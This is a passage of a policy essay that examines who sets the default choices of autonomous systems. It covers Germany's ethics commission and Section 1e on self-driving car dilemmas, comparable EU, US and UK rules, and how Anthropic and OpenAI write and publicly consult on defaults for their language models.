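The commission first met in September 2016 and reported in June 2017. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, led its 14 members. They included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a Catholic auxiliary bishop, senior managers from Daimler and Volkswagen, and the heads of Germany's automobile club and its federation of consumer organisations. No member represented an organisation of pedestrians or cyclists, the people most at risk from a rule that favoured passengers.

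The Ethics Commission wrote 20 rules. Three of them deal with unavoidable harm:

- **Rule 7:** Protecting human life comes before protecting animals or property.
- **Rule 8:** A genuine choice between one life and another depends on the situation, so no program can settle it in a way that is beyond ethical question.
- **Rule 9:** Cars may not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, and may not "offset" victims against one another. Programming that reduces the number of injuries may be justifiable. People who help to create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who do not.

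Rule 9 seems to forbid trading lives and then to permit something very similar, and the commission's explanation has the same tension. To support saving the greater number, the commission argued that when designers write the program, nobody knows who the victims will be, so a program that lowers everyone's risk equally is in everyone's interest, including that of the people it later harms. The commission compared this with compulsory vaccination, which injures a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand.

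Against this, the commission cited a 2006 judgment on a law on shooting down hijacked aircraft. The Constitutional Court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because that would treat them as mere instruments. The commission therefore refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It added that a different decision might be right when several people are already in danger, and that it seemed reasonable in such cases to choose the action that would kill the fewest people. The members could not agree on this point and asked for further study.

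The vaccination argument is promising, but it requires a program to lower everyone's risk equally, and no program does, because people use the roads differently. In the table above, replacing human drivers with cars that count everyone equally cuts the driver's risk by 75 percent and the walker's by 70 percent. A looser condition, that nobody's risk should rise, would allow both kinds of self-driving car and so would give no reason to choose one over the other.

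The Ethics Commission also worried about taking the decision away from the person in the car, and saw a danger of the state prescribing the right way to die. It imagined a driver on a hillside road who comes upon children playing and must either drive over the cliff or risk killing them. If the car is automated, a programmer or a learning system makes that choice for him, so the choice is not his own even if it is correct.

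That is a serious complaint on the driver's behalf, but someone else decides for the children whether the choice is left to the driver or set by law. They have even less control over a stranger's reflexes than over a published law. The commission was more convincing about machines that affect only their user. It accepted care robots that lay out a patient's medicine but not ones that force her to take it, which is close to Leben's view that a refusal should override the default.

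### Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act

The government put some of these rules into the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), its bill on autonomous driving. Parliament passed the bill almost unchanged, and it came into force in July 2021. Section 1e requires a self-driving car to have an accident-avoidance system that does the following:

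- It aims to avoid and reduce harm.
- If harm to one legally protected interest or another is unavoidable, it considers how important each is and gives human life the highest priority.
- If every option endangers human life, it gives no further weight to personal characteristics.

The law also keeps people involved in other ways. Cars may drive themselves only in areas that the authorities have approved. A human supervisor, who can be somewhere else, must be able to switch off self-driving at any time. But if the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger someone, the car must not carry it out and must bring itself to a safe state. The owner must store data about accidents and near misses so officials can examine how a default worked in practice.

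Officials have less control beforehand. The manufacturer must formally declare that its car meets the requirements of section 1e. The German federal government said in its explanation of the bill that, for a transitional period, this declaration would be enough where the authorities could not yet test a requirement. Even if a legislature had authorised the rule, the public had to trust the company to have followed it during that period.

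The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), an ordinance that parliament last amended in May 2026, added more detailed requirements. As issued, it included a provision nicknamed the Mercedes rule. When a car can protect its occupants only by endangering the lives of others, it must not give their protection lower priority than the occupants'. Under this rule, von Hugo's 2016 answer would be illegal.

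Leben's rule would probably break the ban too. His car uses age and size to predict who would survive an impact, so it might steer towards a woman of 30 instead of a man of 80 because she is more likely to live. He could say that the car gives weight only to expected harm and uses age as evidence of it, but this defence looks weak because the government's explanation lists age and physical constitution among the characteristics that a car may not use for weighting. Counting QALYs would break the ban more clearly. A version of leximin that estimated harm only from speed, angle of impact and whether someone was inside a vehicle could probably comply.

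### The choice the German law leaves open

Suppose a car cannot stop and will hit five people unless it steers into one other person. Under Section 1e, the car should reduce harm, which suggests steering. Most German legal scholars believe that the constitution's guarantee of human dignity forbids sacrificing one person to save others, which suggests not steering. The statute does not resolve this conflict, because it neither includes the commission's ban on offsetting victims nor requires cars to protect the larger group.

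The German federal government said it could not regulate individual dilemmas because any list would be incomplete, and that general rules gave programmers a better framework. That is a good reason not to legislate for every imaginable crash, but it does little to justify leaving out the number of people at risk, since "protect the larger group" and "ignore the size of the group" are both general rules.

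If every death were certain, the options in this case would be:

| Program | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| Never steer into someone who was not in danger | 5 |
| Choose at random | 3 |
| Always protect the larger group | 1 |

A manufacturer could argue that any of these complies with section 1e, though the last fits its wording best. The law settled the points on which nearly everyone agreed, such as putting people before property, but left companies to decide the question that most needed a decision by public authority. Companies are unlikely to disclose their choice, given what happened to von Hugo.

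One defence of this silence is that real cars compare rough probabilities rather than choose between certain deaths. A car may be able to count the people in its path but not predict their injuries. This weakens the comparison with shooting down an aircraft, where the state would deliberately kill the passengers. But the law has more to settle when outcomes are uncertain. A manufacturer has to decide whether a 10 percent risk to one person is better than a 3 percent risk to each of five, and the statute provides no figure to guide that choice.

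European human rights law does not clearly settle the question. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires states to protect life, which gives some support to saving the larger group, but the European Court of Human Rights has not ruled on a case like this. The nearest precedent may be its ruling on the 2002 Moscow theatre siege, in which the authorities released gas that affected both the terrorists and their hostages. The court did not find that using the gas violated the right to life, relying on the hostages' real chance of survival. However, the gas was meant to save the hostages it endangered, while a single pedestrian endangered by a car swerving to save others does not benefit from the risk.

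Legislators could fill most of the gap with general rules, without listing dilemmas. They could specify whether the number of people harmed matters, how much more a large loss counts than several small ones, and how much danger a car may impose on someone who was safe before it swerved. Otherwise, each manufacturer has to make these choices itself.

### Laws elsewhere

The European Union adopted similar rules for fully automated vehicles in August 2022. They also forbid weighting people by personal characteristics and giving people outside the car lower priority than those inside. They include a further provision that a car should take account of how vulnerable road users are. This is easy to apply to a cyclist, who is in danger because she has no car around her, but harder to apply to a frail pedestrian, whose vulnerability is also a personal characteristic. The rules require cars to minimise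 risks but, like section 1e, do not specify whether a car should protect a larger group at the expense of a smaller one.

As of 2023, no federal or state law in the United States specified how driverless cars should choose between people. A 2021 Arizona statute requires a driverless car to reach a "minimal risk condition" if its system fails. This is a state that makes a crash less likely, such as being stopped.

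Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead requires ministers to publish safety principles, after consulting the industry and groups representing road users. The principles must aim to make self-driving cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The consultation gives pedestrians a voice they lacked on the German commission. But a standard for overall safety has the same problem as the manufacturer's appeal to its record, because a car can meet the standard and still favour its passengers.

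### How AI companies set defaults

Language models that work by themselves also need a default for when they cannot reach anyone, and the companies that develop them write it. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic tells the model to avoid long waits for human input by finding a way to ask, or by making its choices clear and reversible while it continues working. The model should be most willing to pause just before a destructive action. OpenAI's Model Spec similarly tells the company's models to consider the consequences of a wrong assumption before deciding whether to ask a question. Both resemble the rule that a care robot should ask when the likely loss from guessing exceeds the loss from waiting.

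Both documents also separate defaults that customers can change from limits that they cannot. Anthropic lets businesses restrict what Claude talks about, for example, but they cannot stop it from referring people to emergency services when a life is at risk. Like Leben's default, but on a smaller scale, this rule puts survival first for a person whose wishes the model may not know. It also protects her from the business that deployed the model. Few people would object to the rule itself, but they can still ask why the company decides which defaults are fixed.

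Consultation is a partial answer to the question of who may choose the default. Anthropic sought comments from outside experts on its constitution, OpenAI invites public feedback on the Model Spec, and two experiments went further than either.

In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The resulting constitution shared about half its ideas with the one Anthropic had written. A model trained on the public constitution was about as good at language and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's, and it showed less bias in tests covering nine social categories.

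The experiment shows that public input need not make a model worse. It also illustrates Seth Baum's argument. The organisers decided to count only Americans, although people in other countries use the same models. They measured opinion by votes on short statements, kept principles that had support across different groups of voters, then merged and reworded them for training. These decisions were sensible, but the participants did not make them. Leaving out divisive statements also means that a model gets no public guidance on the questions where people disagree most.

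In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers from its models and compared their views with its Model Spec. Their views mostly matched the Spec. Where they differed, OpenAI adopted some changes and put off or rejected others. The participants therefore influenced the default, but only OpenAI could change it.

Written principles can also make agreement look greater than it is. In 2019, Anna Jobin and colleagues reviewed 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI from companies, governments and other bodies. Many endorsed transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but differed on what these words meant and how to apply them. Private companies wrote more of the guidelines than any other kind of author, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America had little representation.

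Consultation doesn't give the people affected a way to overrule the company. The Ethics Commission suggested part of a remedy for cars. It wanted public guidance for programming them, an independent expert body to review that guidance, and a government agency to collect the lessons of crashes. A care robot's default could go through the same review, with patients and nurses among the reviewers. The reviewers would also need the power to make a manufacturer change the default, because otherwise it could ignore their advice.
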